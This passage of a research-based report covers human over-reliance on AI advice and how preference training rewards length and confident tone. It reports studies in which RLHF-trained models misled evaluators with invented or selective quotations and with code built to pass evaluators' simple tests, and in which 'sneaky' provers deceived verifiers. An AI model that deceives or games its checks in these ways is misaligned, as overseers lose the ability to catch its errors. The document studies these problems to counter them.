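A study in *Nature Medicine* comes closer to testing the effect of fluent text, because the AI explained its reasoning in plain language. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's department at Columbia (DBMI), reports that nearly 800 people used the system to diagnose skin conditions. For people without medical training, the explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy stayed steady even when the AI gave convincing reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

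Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as evidence in its own right. This fits the earlier point that a convincing explanation is more useful to a reader who can recognise a bad one. But physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view. That might partly explain why the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse, since they could read the recommendations while still working on a case. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the range of diseases, so this is only a guess.

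Experts may also resist wrong advice because they resist most advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares professionals in a dermatology task with non-experts in an art task. Both groups started at about 51% accuracy, and misleading advice lowered it by 7.1 percentage points among the professionals and 17.2 among the non-experts. The professionals gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion about 15% of the time, and the non-experts about 33%. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, the professionals accepted its correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the non-experts.

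In signal detection terms, neither group could tell good advice from bad, since d′ was slightly below zero in both. The professionals were more reluctant to switch at all, with a much higher c (about 1.16 against 0.47). The groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain this reluctance. If it does, it protected these professionals from bad advice but also made them ignore good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research with a similar pattern, in which experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

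A citation can overcome that reluctance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports how often physicians changed their answers when a language model disagreed with them. The last two rows give the discrimination and response bias calculated from these rates, where changing to the model's answer counts as acceptance.

| | Advice without a supporting citation | Advice with one |
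| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physicians adopted incorrect advice | 8% | 65% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Response bias, c | +0.91 | −0.56 |

When advice came with a citation, the physicians were far more willing to change their answers and worse at telling when they should. This looks like unearned authority, though the comparison has two weaknesses. Advice with and without citations also differed in how often it was right, so physicians had some reason to treat the two differently. The estimates are also probably imprecise. Across all the advice, physicians resisted incorrect suggestions 65% of the time, with a confidence interval from 51% to 78%, and the table divides those cases into smaller groups.

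People without expertise can sometimes use an explanation well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 89% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. That correction rate was higher than with any other kind of support, but still below half. An LSAT question contains the information needed to check the answer, while a picture of a rash is little help to someone who doesn't know what the disease looks like. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify.

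Doctors don't always adopt the AI text they see at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A program used to distinguish the two sets of notes did little better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about errors, because a physician could repeat an occasional chatbot mistake without changing the general pattern of the notes.

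### Which answers users question

Records of ordinary conversations show what people do when nobody has planted an error or told them to look for one. Biswas and Lin searched chatbot answers for appeals to authority and also classified how users replied to those answers, each of which contained something checkable. They counted a reply as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases and otherwise carried on.

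For each feature of an answer, the researchers estimated

log[P(reply) / P(accept)] = α + β × feature + controls,

where "reply" is either checking or challenging, and the feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The table gives e^β, the factor by which the feature multiplies the ratio of that reply to acceptance. If users normally check 10 answers for every 70 they accept, a factor of 1.10 means that they check 11.

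| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| States limits or conditions | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Presents a claim as documented | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Suggests that the user verify it | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Refers to research, experts or another authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

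The last row gives little sign that confident language silenced users, which would have put both figures well below 1. Users challenged confident answers slightly more often, and the small reduction in checking was well within chance (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). References to authority also went with more questioning. Expressions of uncertainty made little difference overall, but in technical conversations uncertain answers drew 8% more checking and 14% less challenging relative to acceptance, which may mean users were more inclined to ask about an uncertain answer than to argue with it.

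These results count against a strong version of the worry about confident AI, but they can't rule out a weaker one. A chatbot may use confident language more on subjects that people already argue about. A user who has just asked for evidence is also likely to get an answer that mentions some, and may then keep asking. The researchers adjusted for the length of answers, so the figures in the table don't show whether people question long answers less. They also didn't establish which answers were correct, so users may have challenged correct answers and accepted wrong ones.

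Some checking is also invisible, because a user who looks up a claim elsewhere, finds it correct and continues the conversation is counted as accepting it. Many users who accepted answers may therefore have been more careful than they appear.

A model based on the user's topic, purpose and stage in the conversation predicted replies better (AUC 0.59) than one based on features of the answer (0.55). Neither score is high, since guessing gives 0.5. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, Biswas and Lin picked out the tenth in which users questioned the answers most. These made up 14% of technical conversations and 5% of those about writing. A programmer who runs the suggested code and reports that it fails counts as challenging the answer, and there is no equally quick test for prose.

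In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who learned the right answer after each round began to match their reliance on a chatbot to its accuracy within a few rounds. Feedback this prompt and clear may be least common where over-reliance is most worrying, according to the paper.

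## How training rewards length and confidence, and how it can stop

Raters who slightly prefer long or confident answers can train a model to write that way almost all the time. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 show parts of this process in small models, and people who vote on newer models still favour long answers. Developers can largely remove the advantage of length from public rankings, but removing it from training is harder. A model that learns to be brief may also leave out warnings or make errors that are harder to catch.

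### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose raters who compare two answers give some weight to length as well as quality. The formula given earlier for their choices then gains a term for length:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + b × (length of A − length of B)),

where sigmoid(x) is shorthand for 1 / (1 + e^−x), r now stands for quality alone, and b is the extra weight that raters give to each word. If 100 extra words add 0.3, the longer of two equally good answers wins 57% of the time. With 300 extra words it wins 71% of the time, and the shorter answer would have to be better by 0.9 to draw level.

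The reward model learns only from which answer won, so nothing tells it to keep r and b apart. It learns to score the sum, quality plus a bonus for length. The language model then trains to maximise

reward − λ × D,

where D measures how far its outputs have moved from those of the original model, and λ sets how strongly the developer discourages such movement. In theory, the best strategy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

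Suppose a model is equally likely to give a short answer or an equally good one with 100 more words. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the model gives it 95% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical best, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a 57% preference among raters can lead a model to choose the longer answer almost every time. Overseers then receive the long answers, and if a developer trains the next model on their votes, the process repeats.

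The same reasoning applies to a confident tone and to any other feature that raters like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar process for agreement with the user, in which preference data skews the reward and the reward then changes the model's behaviour. A small amount of biased data may be enough to skew the reward. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting such as bold text and emojis, researchers introduced a significant bias with less than 1% biased training data.

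### How much of the early improvement was length

Researchers had noticed by 2020 that answers grew longer after RLHF, but mostly treated this as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained a small Llama model on three sets of preferences: people's comparisons of answers to general questions, StackExchange users' votes on technical answers, and program-generated preferences about dialogue.

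The researchers sorted outputs into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band can't come from writing more, so

share not due to length = average gain within bands / total gain.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content and rewarded only closeness to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

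| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the original model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Training for length alone did about as well as training on people's preferences. But AI judges picked the winners, and they may also have favoured long answers. The 2% figure is also uncertain, because few answers to general questions had the same length before and after training. The figure rose to 15% under a stronger limit on how much training could change the model.

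The extra length was not all padding. Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, and these won less often than answers from the model trained for length, even where the picked answers were longer. They suggest that the limit on how far training could move the model from the original ruled out repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

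The raters only mildly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 56% of comparisons for general questions, 60% for technical ones and 63% for dialogue. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer answer. A small reward model can easily detect length but may lack the knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct.

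### Confident answers whose errors raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a model's tone affects the people who rate its outputs. They gave several language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, then asked paid raters to mark errors in the outputs, checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

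| Instruction to the model | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in authoritative outputs, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error they marked was real, raters caught only about 9% of the errors in authoritative outputs, compared with 57% in unsure ones. The researchers served as their own experts, and they checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their estimates of the true error rates are imprecise. Unsure outputs also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. But neither these limitations nor the difference in length explains why raters marked fewer errors where the researchers found more.

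More assertive outputs also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers seemed more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. This is what we would expect from the loop, but one model is weak evidence.

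Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't remove the problem. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges put style above factual accuracy and safety. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring several qualities separately, instead of giving one overall score, made AI judges better at recognising factual accuracy but did not significantly improve paid human raters' performance.

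### More approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the overseer's judgment. They asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced each one. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code.

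The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One imitated people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because the human evaluators relied on simple tests of their own.

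| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| False acceptance rate before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Wrong judgements overall, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. People approved more of them largely because the wrong ones had become more convincing. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective quotations and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. That training rewarded neither length nor tone, so the problem extends to anything a hurried reviewer uses as a sign of quality.

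The time limits probably made the reading results worse. Evaluators had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words. They could read about a fifth of a passage at the 240 words a minute used earlier, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the result varies with evaluators' ability.

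### Objections to the experiment

The most serious objection concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the reading model. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts critique based on the original code, reports that the training program cut each passage to about 480 tokens, which left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't reward correct answers, so training could only make the answers sound more correct.

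The critics repeated the training with a newer Llama model, full passages and a reward model that could see them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the rate for guessing. When the critics cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the original researchers reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That defence has some force, because the official with the report on nurse shortages is in much the same position, as is any rater who doesn't look things up. But a real overseer's lack of time doesn't prevent the model from reading the source, so it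 doesn't justify cutting the passage for the model as well.

The critique doesn't settle the matter either, because the critics corrected one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have learned to make its remaining errors more convincing. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues show that RLHF can make people worse at catching errors, but their figures are a poor estimate of how much ordinary training does so.

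### Evidence from newer models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured misleading language before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language it counted also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The counts don't show how often anyone believed what the model wrote.

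Larger and more recent models still win votes with long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, by which answers users of a chat application choose. When two answers differed by 2,000 tokens, the longer one won 67% of comparisons and the shorter one won 20%, with ties making up much of the rest. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

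People also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may associate a wait with more careful thought, which would be another case of readers mistaking apparent effort for quality. But both slower and longer answers may have been better in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

Some developers have tuned models for such votes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes how an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 took second place on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, with expressive answers full of emojis. The version Meta released to the public lacked that style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The episode shows that a developer expected the style to help win votes, but it doesn't show how many votes the style won.

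There is little evidence about the models of late 2026. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to October and found few comparable measurements of the newest releases. Developers may have weakened the effect since the early experiments, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Removing length from rankings

A ranking that rewards length gives developers a reason to lengthen their models' answers. The usual correction is to estimate b from the votes and then calculate who would have won if both answers had been the same length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, calls this "style control". It measures the difference in length as

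(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so that 20 extra tokens count for a lot when the rival answer has 20 tokens and for very little when it has 500. After normalising these differences, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each kind of formatting. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its equally good rival would win 56% of the time.

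That modest advantage was enough to change the ranking. When length and formatting were controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to a benchmark with an AI judge, which raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured long answers, and it had not yet corrected for length, so the closer agreement is limited evidence that the correction worked. The correction was also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on the answer length the researchers asked for.

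Style control can also overcorrect. If some models write more because they explain their reasoning, and the explanation improves the answer, the calculation attributes part of that improvement to style. LMSYS acknowledges this and says that separating the two effects would require randomised trials. The controls also cover only what someone has thought to measure. *Sentiment Control*, from the same site under its current name, Arena, added emotional tone, but a calm and certain answer can be just as misleading as an enthusiastic one.

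Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows a partial move away from votes in 2026. In June the site began to rank AI agents partly by behaviour, such as how often users had to retry a request. In October it added an index of failures that includes false attribution and claims to have completed work the agent had not done. These measures are closer to what an overseer needs to know than votes are. But none of the corrections changes a model by itself, and a developer who trains on uncorrected votes will still get a model that writes too much.

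### Removing length from the reward

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop length from dominating the training itself. To balance the comparisons, they discarded some until longer answers won about as often as shorter ones. In another method, they added artificial comparisons in which an answer to the right question always beat an answer to a different one, so that the reward model had to attend to content. They also tried dropping very long outputs from training, and a length penalty:

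new reward = reward + (1 − length / N) × s,

where N is a maximum length and s is the typical spread of recent rewards. The table gives the average length and, in brackets, how often the result beat ordinary RLHF, with 50% meaning that neither was better.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary RLHF | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Balanced comparisons | No usable result | 148 tokens (57%) | 82 tokens (44%) |
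| Artificial comparisons | 139 tokens (49%) | 256 tokens (58%) | 112 tokens (44%) |
| Long outputs dropped | 127 tokens (48%) | No usable result | No usable result |
| Length penalty | No usable result | No usable result | 72 tokens (44%) |

Balancing worked very well for technical questions, where the answers became both shorter and better. For general questions, it removed the link between the reward model's scores and length, but the model then predicted people's choices only 53% of the time, little better than a coin toss, so it had apparently learned almost nothing else. For dialogue, scores still correlated with length, at 0.62. The AI judges may have undervalued some shorter answers, so these results could be somewhat better than they look.

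Another weakness of a length penalty is that it subtracts the same amount for every word. Suppose raters overvalue 100 extra words by 0.3 in everyday questions but undervalue them by 0.1 in legal ones, where the extra words are often necessary exceptions. A penalty of 0.3 per 100 words removes the error in everyday answers but worsens the legal error from −0.1 to −0.4.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) takes a more selective approach by giving the reward model two outputs. It trains one to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, then discards the first before training the language model. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting model improved. But discarding the first output may also lose any real benefit of length, and a preference for a confident tone would remain in the second.

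### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward that depends only on whether an answer is right gives a model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a probability q with each answer and trained them with

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 70% earns 0.49 on average. It earns 0.45 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. The highest average reward therefore comes from stating the true probability. Damani and colleagues found that this made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate.

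The method needs questions with known answers, so it is easier to apply to arithmetic than to a policy report. It also trains only the stated confidence level, so a developer would have to train the surrounding prose as well. Otherwise, a model could state 60% and follow it with four paragraphs that sound certain. Rathi and colleagues found that readers tend to interpret a statement as confident when it expresses no doubt.

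### Training for answers that a weaker checker can verify

Another approach rewards a model for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to solve school maths problems and a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether each solution was correct. The strong model received rewards for solutions the verifier accepted, provided they were correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions to get better at detecting them.

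As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same procedure also produces a model that is good at deceiving them. Training for correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to check, though it produced more right answers than training for solutions that were both correct and easy to check. Training with a small verifier can only make a model clearer about things the verifier can check, which may not include whether a cited study exists.

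Wen and colleagues also trained models against the correct answers instead of imitated human judgements. These models were right more often, and when they were wrong they misled people far less than those trained on the flawed rewards. This doesn't contradict the results of Kirchner and colleagues, who compared training for correctness alone with training for both correctness and clarity. Rewarding correctness alone removes an incentive to mislead without adding one to write clearly.

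### Settings and written rules

Developers also control length and tone more directly. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a setting that lets programmers who build on the model choose low, medium or high verbosity. A company can use such a setting to shorten the reports its staff review without retraining the model, though the shorter reports aren't necessarily more accurate.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has included a rule about confidence. The first version, in 2024, ranked a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong one. The ranking doesn't say how much worse each outcome is, and the right amount of hedging depends on that. If confidence adds one point to a right answer and costs three points on a wrong one, it pays only when

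p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3,

which means that the answer must have more than a 75% chance *p* of being right. If a confident mistake costs nine points, the threshold rises to 90%.

More recent statements concern clarity more than confidence. According to Wu and colleagues, OpenAI published examples in September 2026 of how it had reduced stock phrases, awkward wording and low-value detail in two GPT-6 models. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5.5 responds to complaints about jargon by putting the main point earlier. These stated goals and selected examples don't establish how the models usually write. One user found that another model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote more densely than earlier GPT models and took more effort to read, which shows that shorter text isn't always easier to review.

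Changing a model's tone can also affect its accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), who trained five models to sound warmer. Error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady. A developer who trains a model to sound brisk or modest would need to check for a similar loss of accuracy, which standard benchmarks might not reveal.

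### What brevity can cost

Rewarding brevity works only if the model leaves out the right things. Asked whether two drugs are safe together, a model might write "Yes, at normal doses" and omit that the answer is different for people with kidney disease. The short answer could be true for most patients, and a reward for brevity favours it over the fuller one unless raters notice the omission. Park and colleagues found that people notice missing steps much less often than contradictions or invented details. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites research showing that changes in style can alter how well a model performs, so asking for a shorter answer may also affect its quality.

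Concise errors may also be harder to catch because they contain fewer clues. A long, wrong explanation can contradict itself, cite a source that doesn't exist or include a number that a specialist knows is impossible. In the reading task, people often caught the original model's errors because its argument began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. A short false statement such as "The contract expires in March" has none of these clues. It is also easy to read and sounds certain, which both tend to make people more likely to believe it.

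The reviewer can catch such an error only by looking at the contract, so a useful short answer would say which clause gives the date. A reward that penalises word count would discourage naming the clause, because doing so adds words. Developers could instead penalise repetition and unrequested background, while exempting sources, exceptions and statements of doubt. To find out whether the change helped, they would have to plant the same errors in old-style and new-style answers and compare how many errors reviewers approve in each.

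## Interfaces and review procedures that reduce deference

Overseers tend to approve fewer wrong answers when they can open accurate sources, when they have to think before they see the AI's answer, or when a second AI argues the other side. None of these methods works every time, and most take time that an overloaded reviewer doesn't have. Some also make people reject correct answers, which can cancel the benefit if the AI is usually right.

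### Sources and visible contradictions

When an AI system cites sources, an overseer can compare its answer with them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources.

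The last column of the table gives participants' confidence in their final answer when Theta was wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the d′ and c columns, agreement with Theta counts as acceptance.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c | Confidence when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 | 4.92 |
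| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 | 5.61 |

In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so sources helped people tell the two apart without making them more inclined to agree overall. People were still very poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the right ones.

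The improvement took time. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent 1.39 minutes on the question if they had sources and 0.89 minutes if they didn't. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people reached the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a source and 24% if they hadn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

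In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding source links to a wrong answer also raised people's confidence by half a point, and it raised their ratings of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they can't have given the wrong answers much support. Physicians in the study described earlier adopted incorrect advice far more often when it came with a citation. Kim and colleagues' result is better evidence of the effect of sources because they assigned them at random, but they did not test fake or irrelevant ones. A citation probably helps when someone reads the cited page and it contradicts the error, but otherwise it may just make the answer seem more authoritative.

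Reviewers can miss an error even when it directly contradicts a source. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 21 people each reviewed three AI recommendations. Six spotted a recommendation that broke a requirement in their instructions, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a supporting source. Having reviewers do their own research doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people became more confident in a model's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

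Contradictions within an answer are easier to check because the reader doesn't have to leave the page. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory responses and 83% of the consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which would help the many readers who missed these.

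### Marking doubtful passages and shortening the rest

An interface can also highlight passages where the model's confidence is low. According to Kim and colleagues, only some ways of showing uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately in earlier experiments.

The main experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a warning has to be specific to work. They planted errors in AI recommendations and later asked participants whether they had noticed them. People approved the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases where they said they had noticed the problem, 90% where they said they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% where they said they hadn't noticed. They may have misremembered what they noticed. But a general notice that AI can make mistakes would probably leave many readers with only a vague suspicion, which barely lowered approval in this experiment.

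Marking suspected errors mainly helps with overload, by directing a reviewer's limited time. It can also make reviewers trust the unmarked passages more. Suppose a report contains ten errors and a reviewer would normally catch five. If the reviewer checks only the passages that software marks, they will catch six errors if it marks six, but only three if it marks three. An organisation would therefore need to know how many errors the software misses before telling staff to rely on it.

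Another way to reduce overload is to show a short answer and let the reader ask for more detail. This saves reading time, but a short answer doesn't make people sceptical. Kim's participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers that came with no explanation or sources. Many readers might also never ask for the detail, just as most of these participants never opened a link.

Hiding detail can remove what a reader needs to find an error. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing part of an AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution reduced it more. It also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A short answer should therefore keep whatever makes it quick to check. For a claim about a contract's date, it could quote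 the sentence that gives the date and hide the background until someone asks for it.

### Thinking before accepting the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing interrupts people so that they have to think before accepting a recommendation. An interface may make them wait for the AI's answer, request it, or record their own answer first. This is meant to reduce the AI's authority, especially the influence it gains by answering first. It does not reduce overload, because it adds work.

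Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and find a good replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
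| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

In a study of decisions about meals, forcing people to think reduced the share who followed wrong AI advice by 16 percentage points. People without AI still did much better on the same meals, so the intervention recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the whole decision, including the replacement, reliance on wrong advice fell by only four points, which was not statistically significant.

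Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. On the meals it got right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing, as roughly calculated from adjusted averages, though the difference could be chance. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction would be a poor guide to choosing a design.

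Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions about longer AI output, which is closer to what an overseer usually reviews. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

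People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who considered changes to the plan. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the gap may partly reflect harm from the question about changes. A model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks further weakens the evidence for the question about assumptions, because it reversed that question's apparent advantage. In that model, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the control group. Participants thought the two questions together were the most helpful, but that combination did not produce the best results.

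People who record a judgement before consulting an AI can still be talked out of it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before discussing them with an AI adviser. Those who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. The recorded judgement at least shows when someone changed their mind, so a second reviewer could look at those cases first.

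An overseer can't write a whole report before reading the AI's, but the official with the report on nurse shortages could first spend ten minutes writing down the causes they expect, the shortage's rough size, and the well-known studies that ought to appear. Omissions, which are among the errors people miss most often, would then be easier to notice.

### Questions that reduce scrutiny

Getting people to do something before they see an answer can also backfire. Zheng and colleagues studied clarifying questions, which many AI systems now ask to learn what a user wants. Their 180 participants reviewed recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences.

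| | No questions | Clarifying questions first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
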